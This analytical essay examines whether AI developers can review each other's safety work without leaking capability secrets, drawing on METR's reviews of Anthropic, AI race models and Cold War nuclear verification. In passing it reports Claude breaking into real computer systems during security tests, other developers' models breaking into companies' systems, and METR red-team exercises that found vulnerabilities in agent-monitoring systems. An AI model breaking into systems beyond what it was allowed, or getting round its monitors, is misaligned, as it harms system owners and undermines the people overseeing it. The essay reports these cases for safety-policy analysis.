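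A single number is sometimes enough for a rough estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion, which assumes that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. A competitor with its own coding agents could check that assumption against its experience.

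Transcripts and incident logs show both what reviewers gain from deep access and what information they might take away. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, before METR had read anything, staff gathering transcripts for METR's review found a set they had previously missed, which contained a fourth break-in.

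Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The transcripts included records from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. A competitor with the same files could see in detail how Anthropic trains Claude, and would have a large supply of Claude's work for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Giving a competitor only the transcripts of the four break-ins would reveal far less, but the competitor would then have to trust that Anthropic's search hadn't missed other serious cases.

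METR did not finish checking the most direct evidence of restraint, which is how Anthropic uses its computing power. It had planned to examine the split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power, gives a snapshot of the company's own figures, and says that embedded evaluators will monitor such measures. For now, competitors have Anthropic's figures, but METR has not verified them.

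Of the things a safety review can examine, safeguards reveal the least about how capable a model is. METR's list of its recent work includes two three-week exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, joined at OpenAI by someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. A competitor could run similar attacks without seeing how the other developer trains its models, though it would learn where the defences were weak. If competitors ever review each other's internal systems, starting with safeguards would probably disadvantage them the least.

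Safety research done by an unreleased model can reveal almost as much about the model's capabilities as test scores do. This is an inference, but METR's June tests of Mythos 5 lend it some support. On an open-ended research task, METR saw the model choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. A competitor that read the full record of a safety project could spot similar weaknesses, or notice that a newer model no longer had them.

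The record could also show how far ahead the model was. Suppose two developers' models work on the same problem, and new models halve the computing power needed for such work every three months. If one model needed a quarter of the computing power the other did, it would be about six months ahead. A finished safety paper might not show this, because it leaves out most of the failed experiments and may not say how much humans helped. But a reviewer needs the full record to check whether the result is sound, so the more thoroughly a competitor checked the research, the better it could judge the model that produced it.

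### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would expose trade secrets and that embedded staff might take what they learned to rivals.

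The talks covered two ways to prevent leaks. A developer's employees could watch the evaluators work, or an evaluator embedded at one developer could be barred from working at another at the same time. Another person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

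*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports the companies' responses. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it can review and approve reports from new firms until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports, and said that it normally removes only confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts. Both companies may have softened their positions during the talks, since Reuters' sources said each had wanted strict control until at least 5 October.

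Some evaluators apparently get better terms. According to a contract Reuters saw, developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the developer's consent.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this report, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, a broader right than the one it announced on 15 October. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also listed in a table what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

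METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. METR had, however, found Anthropic's redactions reasonable in its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), although four of the five protected intellectual property.

Anthropic told METR that the November redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is the best evidence that a safety review and a competitor's intelligence report would contain much of the same material. But it comes from a review of research speed, which is closer to capability than most safety topics. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review of misalignment, but that review was much less detailed.

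### Trusting a review that rivals cannot read

An outside reviewer lets a competitor learn something about Anthropic without seeing its secrets, but the competitor has to trust the reviewer. In the earlier example of a review that was hard to fake, 90% of sincere developers and 30% of insincere ones passed, so a pass was enough to justify restraint. Suppose the competitor also suspects that the reviewer might have passed anyone, because the developer misled the reviewer or the reviewer feared losing access. If the chance of that is above about 23%, insincere developers pass more than half as often as sincere ones, and a pass no longer justifies restraint.

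METR has given competitors some reason to put that chance lower. It took no payment from Anthropic for the investigation, though it used Anthropic's models for free, and it published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

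Other details are less reassuring. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information, and it offered a job to a member of METR's team before or during the work. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict checked the work. To its credit, METR disclosed all this, but an evaluator whose staff might want to work for the company it reviews has a reason to be lenient.

A competitor that METR has reviewed can also judge METR from experience, which the public can't. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI can't read the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but it knows whether METR found OpenAI's real weaknesses, described them fairly and kept OpenAI's secrets. If METR did all three, OpenAI has good reason to believe what METR says about Anthropic.

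This advantage depends on the same reviewer working for several rivals. A rule against working at two developers at once would protect secrets. But if it covered whole organisations and not just individual staff, each developer would have a reviewer that its rivals knew less well. METR already separates its staff to some extent. According to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about a developer's non-public models, which they discuss under codenames.

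An organisation that holds the secrets of several developers is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A competing developer that trusted METR's honesty would still have to trust its security before giving it access.

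Even a competitor that trusted METR completely would have learned little from it about whether Anthropic would show restraint. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. This does not show that Anthropic is insincere, because it has said only that it would slow down if others verifiably did too. But a competitor that believes METR now has reason to think Anthropic is speeding up, and may decide that it must speed up too.

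A narrower review might show competitors more about a developer's restraint and less about its capability. Developers have not yet agreed on a limit, but if they did, METR could check their records and publish only whether each had kept to it, without describing how anyone trains a model. METR would still need access to computing records, including through the kind of check that Anthropic dropped.

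## What happens when racers learn who is ahead

A developer that learns it is behind might cut its safety tests to catch up, or it might decide it cannot win and put in less effort. A developer that learns it is ahead might take more care, or it might hurry to finish before anyone overtakes it. Researchers have used mathematical models of races to work out when each response is likely. The best-known model suggests that rivals are safer when they know less about each other.

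### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

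A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. For AI companies, enmity would include the money and influence that a winner would keep from the others, and any dislike between the people in charge.

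The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions adds at most 1 to its score. This will seldom change the winner if capabilities range up to 10, but it always can if they range only up to 0.5.

Suppose there are two developers, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the laggard must choose a level more than Δ below *s*, so the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile when

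*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

With enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows every precaution. A small lead is so dangerous because the two developers undercut each other. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the laggard could expect a payoff of 0.3 from accepting defeat but almost 0.5 from overtaking. The leader would then have to cut its own precautions, and the undercutting would continue until the leader's safety level reached 0.2. At that point the laggard could expect no more than 0.1 either way, so it would have no reason to overtake.

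### Why knowing more can be dangerous

A developer that knows only its own capability has to guess how close its rival is. When two developers compete, each then chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity (*e*) is 0.5, a leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40% however far behind the rival is.

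If both sides knew that the rival's capability was 0.8, they would know that the lead was only 0.1, and the risk would rise to 80%. If they knew that it was 0.3, the leader could take every precaution and the risk would fall to zero. With this leader, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer if that capability is below 0.6 and more dangerous if it is above 0.6.

The table gives the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that two teams might have. The figures follow from the paper's formulas.

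| What each team knows | μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | μ = 1, *e* = 1 | μ = 2, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No team's capability** | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| **Only its own** | 56% | 19% | 67% | 33% |
| **Both teams'** | 42% | 23% | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases as the teams know more. The first column is an exception, and later in the paper they acknowledge that public information can be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low.

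Knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous at higher values of μ because near ties are more common than races between two weak teams. When teams know only their own capabilities, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If capabilities range up to 10, the chance that both are below 1 is 1%. When teams know each other's capabilities, they take risks if their capabilities are close, and the chance that the two are within 1 of each other over the same range is 19%.

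Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were more or less in that position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A developer today has to test its models to sell them, so it already knows its own capability, and mutual safety review could at most add knowledge of its rival's.

The model's result depends on the rule that the higher score always wins, which makes even a tiny advantage worth a large risk. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. That is probably true of testing an AI system for weeks before its release, but some alignment research also makes a system more useful to customers.

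The teams in the model also cannot make agreements with each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to avoid a race to the bottom, and note that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach. Leaving agreements out is a serious gap when the model is applied to mutual safety review, whose main purpose is to make an agreement on restraint believable.

Cooperation might also reduce enmity. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the 2013 model to support letting laboratories test each other's models and share information about incidents. In the table's second column, learning the rival's capability raises the risk from 19% to 23%. If cooperation also reduced enmity from 0.5 to 0.4, the risk would fall back to 19%. Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies, but the calculation suggests that a modest improvement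 in relations could offset the harm from learning who is ahead.

### When knowledge makes the race safer

Luck also matters in real research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the earlier model but gives the weaker side some chance of winning. The paper is about states competing for a dangerous military technology, and advanced AI is one of its examples.

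The new element, called decisiveness, is how strongly a small advantage in performance affects the odds of winning. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is about 52% when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10 and almost 100% when it is 100.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, which sets enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness exceeds about 6. At that level, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a racer a 65% chance of winning.

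Even in a perfectly decisive race, where the better score always wins, making capabilities public increases the danger only if the range of capabilities (μ) is wide enough for the level of enmity. With enmity of 0.5, the 2013 formulas put the threshold at a μ of about 1.67. With the values in the main simulation, they give a risk of 49.5% for both public and private knowledge, so public knowledge does almost no harm there.

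Decisiveness matters most when both sides know they are nearly tied. If the slightest advantage settles the race, both cut their precautions to get it. As luck plays a larger part, they quickly become more careful because cutting corners gains them little. States that know only their own capability respond to this change more slowly. A weak state keeps taking risks because it fears its rival is stronger, even when the rival is so far ahead that the risks are pointless.

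Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War cases. President Eisenhower had given speed low priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States then sped up and launched its own four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990. Its rivals did not know how far it had got, so they did not try to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

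Whether the AI race is highly decisive depends partly on what the winner gets. Several companies now sell advanced models, and being a few months behind does not put any of them out of business. But if AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead could grow quickly. A company that expects this, rightly or wrongly, will treat the race as highly decisive and be more tempted to cut corners when it learns that a rival is close.

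Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily on building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness about capabilities is most useful early in a race, while nobody is sure what will work. This weakens the case for mutual safety review if AI developers are already confident about how to build much stronger models.

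In their model, the race also becomes more dangerous when the loser can cause a disaster too, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This version fits AI better than one in which only the winner's safety matters, because a developer's AI models can do harm without the developer winning a race. In 2026, AI models from several developers broke into other companies' systems.

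Hostility can reverse the effect of a large lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states racing for risky technology, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A laggard that expects defeat to be ruinous has little to lose by taking risks, so telling it that it is far behind may not make it more cautious.

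### Giving up or gambling

Economists have modeled a similar problem in patent races, where companies spend money on research to be first with an invention. In these models, close rivals spend the most, and a company that is far behind may give up. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and an extra burst of research costs 15. For a company level with its rival, that research might raise the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, a gain worth 20. For a distant follower, it might raise the chance only from 2% to 7%, a gain worth 5, so the follower saves its money and the leader can then spend less too.

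*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI races, traces research on this question to the 1980s, when economists including Harris and Vickers studied companies that could watch each other's progress. In some of these models, even a tiny lead makes the follower quit, because the leader can see and match whatever it does. If the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay, the follower may overtake it unnoticed, so it has a reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh also focus on the speed of monitoring in a 2026 model of two competing developers. Quick and reliable review could therefore end some races that secrecy would prolong.

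But AI developers have less reason to give up when they fall behind, because the second-best developer can still earn billions, while a company that comes second in a patent race may get nothing. The older patent models also leave out the danger that a hurried winner poses to everyone else. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a shared risk of disaster and a delay before others can see a developer's internal capabilities.

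Experiments give some idea of how people behave when they fall behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice always pays more in the current round, but each unsafe choice adds to the company's risk of failure at the end. Only the company that is ahead at the end faces that risk, and if it fails, it loses the prize and everything it has earned.

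In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players became more likely to develop unsafely when they fell behind or when their rival had developed unsafely. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices once the analysis accounted for the state of the race. Unsafe choices were less common, but still occurred, when the risk of failure was highest.

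A follower in such a game has good reason to gamble, because its unsafe choices can hurt it only if it gets ahead. It would have more to fear in a race that could end in disaster for everyone. The players also had much less at stake than a company's directors would. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a developer will slow down when it learns from a review that it is losing.

### The missile gap

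In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile and two months later launched Sputnik. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

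The missile gap was in America's favour. In June 1961, American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had 40.

On 21 October, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, made the American advantage public in a speech to business leaders in Virginia. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver in a first strike. The Kennedy administration wanted to reassure its allies and warn Khrushchev during a crisis over Berlin.

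Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of how private information can be dangerous. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to think the United States was too far behind to compete. But it offered no proof, and the Americans, fearing that they were weak, built faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shown how few missiles it had.

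This explains the early build-up better than what came next. The United States knew by September 1961 that it was far ahead, yet it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. Kennedy had sped up the missile programmes in the spring of 1961, before the intelligence agencies revised their estimates. The new estimates removed the original reason for hurrying, but by then the programme had other supporters. The Air Force wanted even more missiles than Kennedy approved, and many members of Congress supported a large force. American officials also expected the Soviet Union to build more.

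The missile gap is only a partial test of the model, because it was mostly about how many weapons to build, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that each state has fixed resources and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. But AI developers could react in a similar way. A company that has signed contracts for data centres and promised growth to investors may not slow down when it learns that its rival is weaker than it feared.

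Historians disagree about whether Gilpatric's speech also made the Soviet Union take more risks. In the spring of 1962, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which led to the crisis that October. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory but many with a shorter range, so placing some in Cuba was a quick way to narrow the gap. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. The speech had exposed his bluff and may have made a quick remedy more attractive.

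But Khrushchev also said in his memoirs that he wanted to protect Cuba. American-backed exiles had tried to invade it in April 1961, and the United States was still trying to overthrow its government. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey. He had always known how few missiles he had, and he made his decision several months after the speech. The speech alone is therefore unlikely to have led to the Cuban missile crisis, though it probably increased the pressure on him.

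Khrushchev already knew he was behind. The speech revealed this to his allies and opponents, and showed him that the Americans knew. This suggests that AI developers should be especially careful about publishing review findings about who is ahead. A company that learns privately that it is behind may be tempted to hurry, and it will be under even more pressure to do so if its customers and investors find out.

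### What AI developers already know

AI developers already know a good deal about each other's released models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had found in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic was about four months ahead.

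This apparent lead lasted about a week. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and on the 17th Epoch reported that it roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI must have had a nearly finished model when Anthropic appeared to be four months ahead. The public scores were accurate for the released models but were a poor guide to the companies' relative position.

Reviews of released models, like those of 2025, would therefore add little to what rivals know about who is ahead. Unreleased models are harder to judge, but their developers don't keep them completely secret. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to preserve OpenAI's charitable mission, described what OpenAI had disclosed about an Astra model before releasing it. OpenAI had classed the model's cyber capabilities as critical, paused some of its training and testing, and restarted its largest training run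 on 28 August. A rival could tell from this that a powerful model was coming and roughly when, but could not compare it with its own.

A review with access to unreleased models would fill that gap, since evidence about safety often shows how capable a model is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies' released models are tied and that each company's best internal model is between zero and six months ahead of its released one, with every value equally likely. Their best models would be two months apart on average, with only a one in four chance of being more than three months apart.

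Reviewers would therefore usually confirm that the race was close. In the 2013 model a close race is the most dangerous kind, but the companies already suspect that they are in one, so confirmation may not change much. They would learn more in the rarer cases where one had a large hidden lead. The leader could then be more careful, or it could instead use the news to attract investors and staff. The other company might give up or, like the people in the experiment, take more risks.

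A single review would also go out of date quickly. A two-month gap can disappear with the next training run, and a company that discovers it is behind will try to close it. To use their relative position to negotiate restraint, the developers would need regular reviews, and each review would give the trailing company another chance to react.

### The case for telling rivals who is ahead

Secrecy can also drive a race by allowing false fears to persist. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would have one first, but the German project never came close. Albert Einstein had encouraged the American government to take up the research. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

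Racing can also create secrecy, which prolongs such fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. It also warns that officials could accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. If they were wrong about being behind, they would take that risk needlessly.

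*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which the laggard in a race agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Two developers that do not know how far apart they are therefore cannot tell whether such a pact would work for them.

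OpenAI has made a promise that depends even more directly on knowing who is ahead. Its 2018 charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" at building AGI, which the charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

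OpenAI cannot apply that test using only a rival's released models. It would have to know how good the rival's unreleased models were and how quickly they were improving, and have evidence that the rival was safety-conscious. Mutual safety review could provide all of this. That access might speed up a race, but it could also let OpenAI keep its promise to leave the race.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still means to keep that promise. On 26 April 2026, its chief executive published a new statement of principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits the promise but does not withdraw it. In it, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-August, with the promise unchanged.

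OpenAI is also legally required to publish the charter, under an agreement it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) when it restructured. Not For Private Gain says that the restructuring agreements also require OpenAI to adopt the charter as its principles. In September, the group asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on its mission and to explain how it was preparing to carry it out. The report was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it.

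OpenAI's recent statements suggest that it would be reluctant to step aside. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, one proposal was to merge the main laboratories, but Altman preferred international regulation. He also said that OpenAI could not afford to fall behind while it waited for others to agree. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement published on 30 November, OpenAI argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. That argument is hard to reconcile with a promise to help a single rival finish first.

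The charter's promise also does not specify which company should stop in a tie, for example if reviews showed that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

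## Measuring nuclear tests and warheads without revealing their design

Developers may race harder once they learn who is ahead, so an ideal review would show whether a rival was keeping its promises without revealing how good its models were. Governments have spent decades trying to design nuclear inspections that work this way. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's explosions without learning how the bombs worked, and British and Norwegian teams practised checking a warhead that the inspectors could not look at.

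### How an inspection can reveal too much

States could save a great deal of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors with enough access to confirm compliance would also see things that could help an enemy attack or outbuild them. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other would cheat, incomplete because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

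In their model, one state may secretly try to build a new weapon while another watches it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping an agreement is worth 10 to the first state. A secret programme costs 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 60. If the programme fails and nobody notices, the state still has the agreement. Without monitoring, cheating is worth 14 (10% of 60 plus 90% of 10, minus the cost of 1). If inspectors would catch a failed attempt with probability *d*, and the state would then lose the agreement, cheating is worth 14 − 9*d*. Cheating is therefore no better than keeping the agreement if *d* is at least 4/9, or about 44%.

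The second state also has to prefer the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to it as well, but every 10 percentage points of detection give it military knowledge worth 2 if it breaks the agreement. It will keep the agreement only if *d* is no more than 50%, so any rate between 44% and 50% would suit both states. But if every 10 points give it knowledge worth 3, the limit falls to 33%, and no rate suits both.

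A more valuable weapon needs closer inspection. If the weapon were worth 70 instead of 60, *d* would have to be at least 56%, which is above even the 50% limit. AI developers that expect a short secret lead to decide the race would have the same difficulty, since they would need to see more of each other's work when it was most valuable. But Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections reveal nothing of military use, an agreement is always possible, no matter how tempting it is to cheat.

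Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

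An AI developer's refusal to admit a rival's inspectors would be just as hard to interpret. The developer might be breaking a promise or only protecting its training methods. It might also be hiding weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". A developer that is behind the leader could have a similar reason to refuse if its investors think it is level.

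The great powers of that period agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. AI chips are more like those factories than like warships.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect each side and report only whether it had complied. METR's work at Anthropic comes close to this, but a developer has to trust both METR's honesty and its security. Nuclear scientists have tried to reduce the need for such trust by choosing carefully what to measure and having instruments measure it.

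### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests from inside the test site. The experiment concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had ratified the treaty, though both said they were observing it.

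The American government used seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union to accuse it of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. But hot rock beneath Nevada weakens these waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet test sites does, so a formula based on Nevada made Soviet tests look too large. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit after the best available correction, but only by as much as random error would explain.

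The Reagan administration wanted to use a method called CORRTEX instead. As the Los Angeles Times' *May Set Precedent on Verification* describes it, technicians lower a cable into the ground about 30 feet from the hole that contains the bomb and send electrical signals along it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the returning signals show how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so scientists can work out the yield. The Soviet government and many American specialists thought seismic measurements were good enough.

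The two governments decided to try both methods. Weapons scientists worked out the details in Geneva, and the foreign ministers signed an agreement in Moscow in May 1988. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada bomb would yield 100 to 150 kilotons and that both sides would share the data from both methods.

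Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated from seismic waves that the Soviet bomb had a yield of 113 kilotons, very near the results from the site. They put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.28 with 68% confidence, or 88 to 145 kilotons. The 95% range would be roughly 70 to 183 kilotons, so one seismic measurement could not rule out a modest breach, though a large breach would have been hard to hide.

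The cable method protected the bomb's design mainly by measuring the rock around the bomb, so inspectors did not need to see inside the canister that held it. But a cable near a nuclear explosion can act as an aerial and pick up an electromagnetic pulse, which carries information about how the bomb works. The Americans discussed this problem with the Soviet team. A National Archives list of papers they gave the team includes a preliminary evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device" and a memo on intrusiveness.

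After the second test, the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective and nonintrusive and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The negotiators eventually included both methods in a protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1974). If one country planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure it with cables, seismic stations or both. For a planned test between 35 and 50 kilotons, the other country could inspect the site and collect rock samples. During the first five years, each side could also use cables on smaller tests if the other held fewer than two large ones a year, partly for "building confidence in the implementation of this Protocol".

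The US Senate consented to the treaty on 25 September 1990, and it took effect on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the Americans never applied the new rules to a Soviet test.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to further limits was the Reagan and Bush administrations' wish to go on testing, not verification, and that doubts about measuring Soviet explosions gave them a reason to delay. The existing limit had also been chosen to do little harm to the American weapons programme. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. The treaty also gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads before the limit took effect.

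The experiment therefore settled a technical dispute without persuading either government to stop testing. It may still have made later cooperation easier. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. AI developers could similarly agree on how to measure something and still disagree about whether to limit it. But once they had tested a method together, a developer that opposed a limit could no longer use the lack of a method as an excuse.

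### Checking a warhead through an information barrier

Both governments were willing to share the yield of a test. Direct measurements of a warhead are more sensitive because they can contain clues to its design. In July 1989, American scientists measured the gamma rays from a Soviet cruise-missile warhead aboard a ship in the Black Sea. They learned that only about 4% of the uranium was uranium-238, so nearly all of it was highly enriched, and that there was almost no heavy metal between the uranium and the detector. A later analysis concluded that these measurements revealed no sensitive design information, but a government could hardly assume the same of every warhead.

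The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had already included a way around this problem. A Soviet factory made both banned and permitted missiles, and the Americans needed to know which kind was leaving it. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Such a sensor is an information barrier, a device or procedure that measures something secret and reveals only what both sides have agreed to share.

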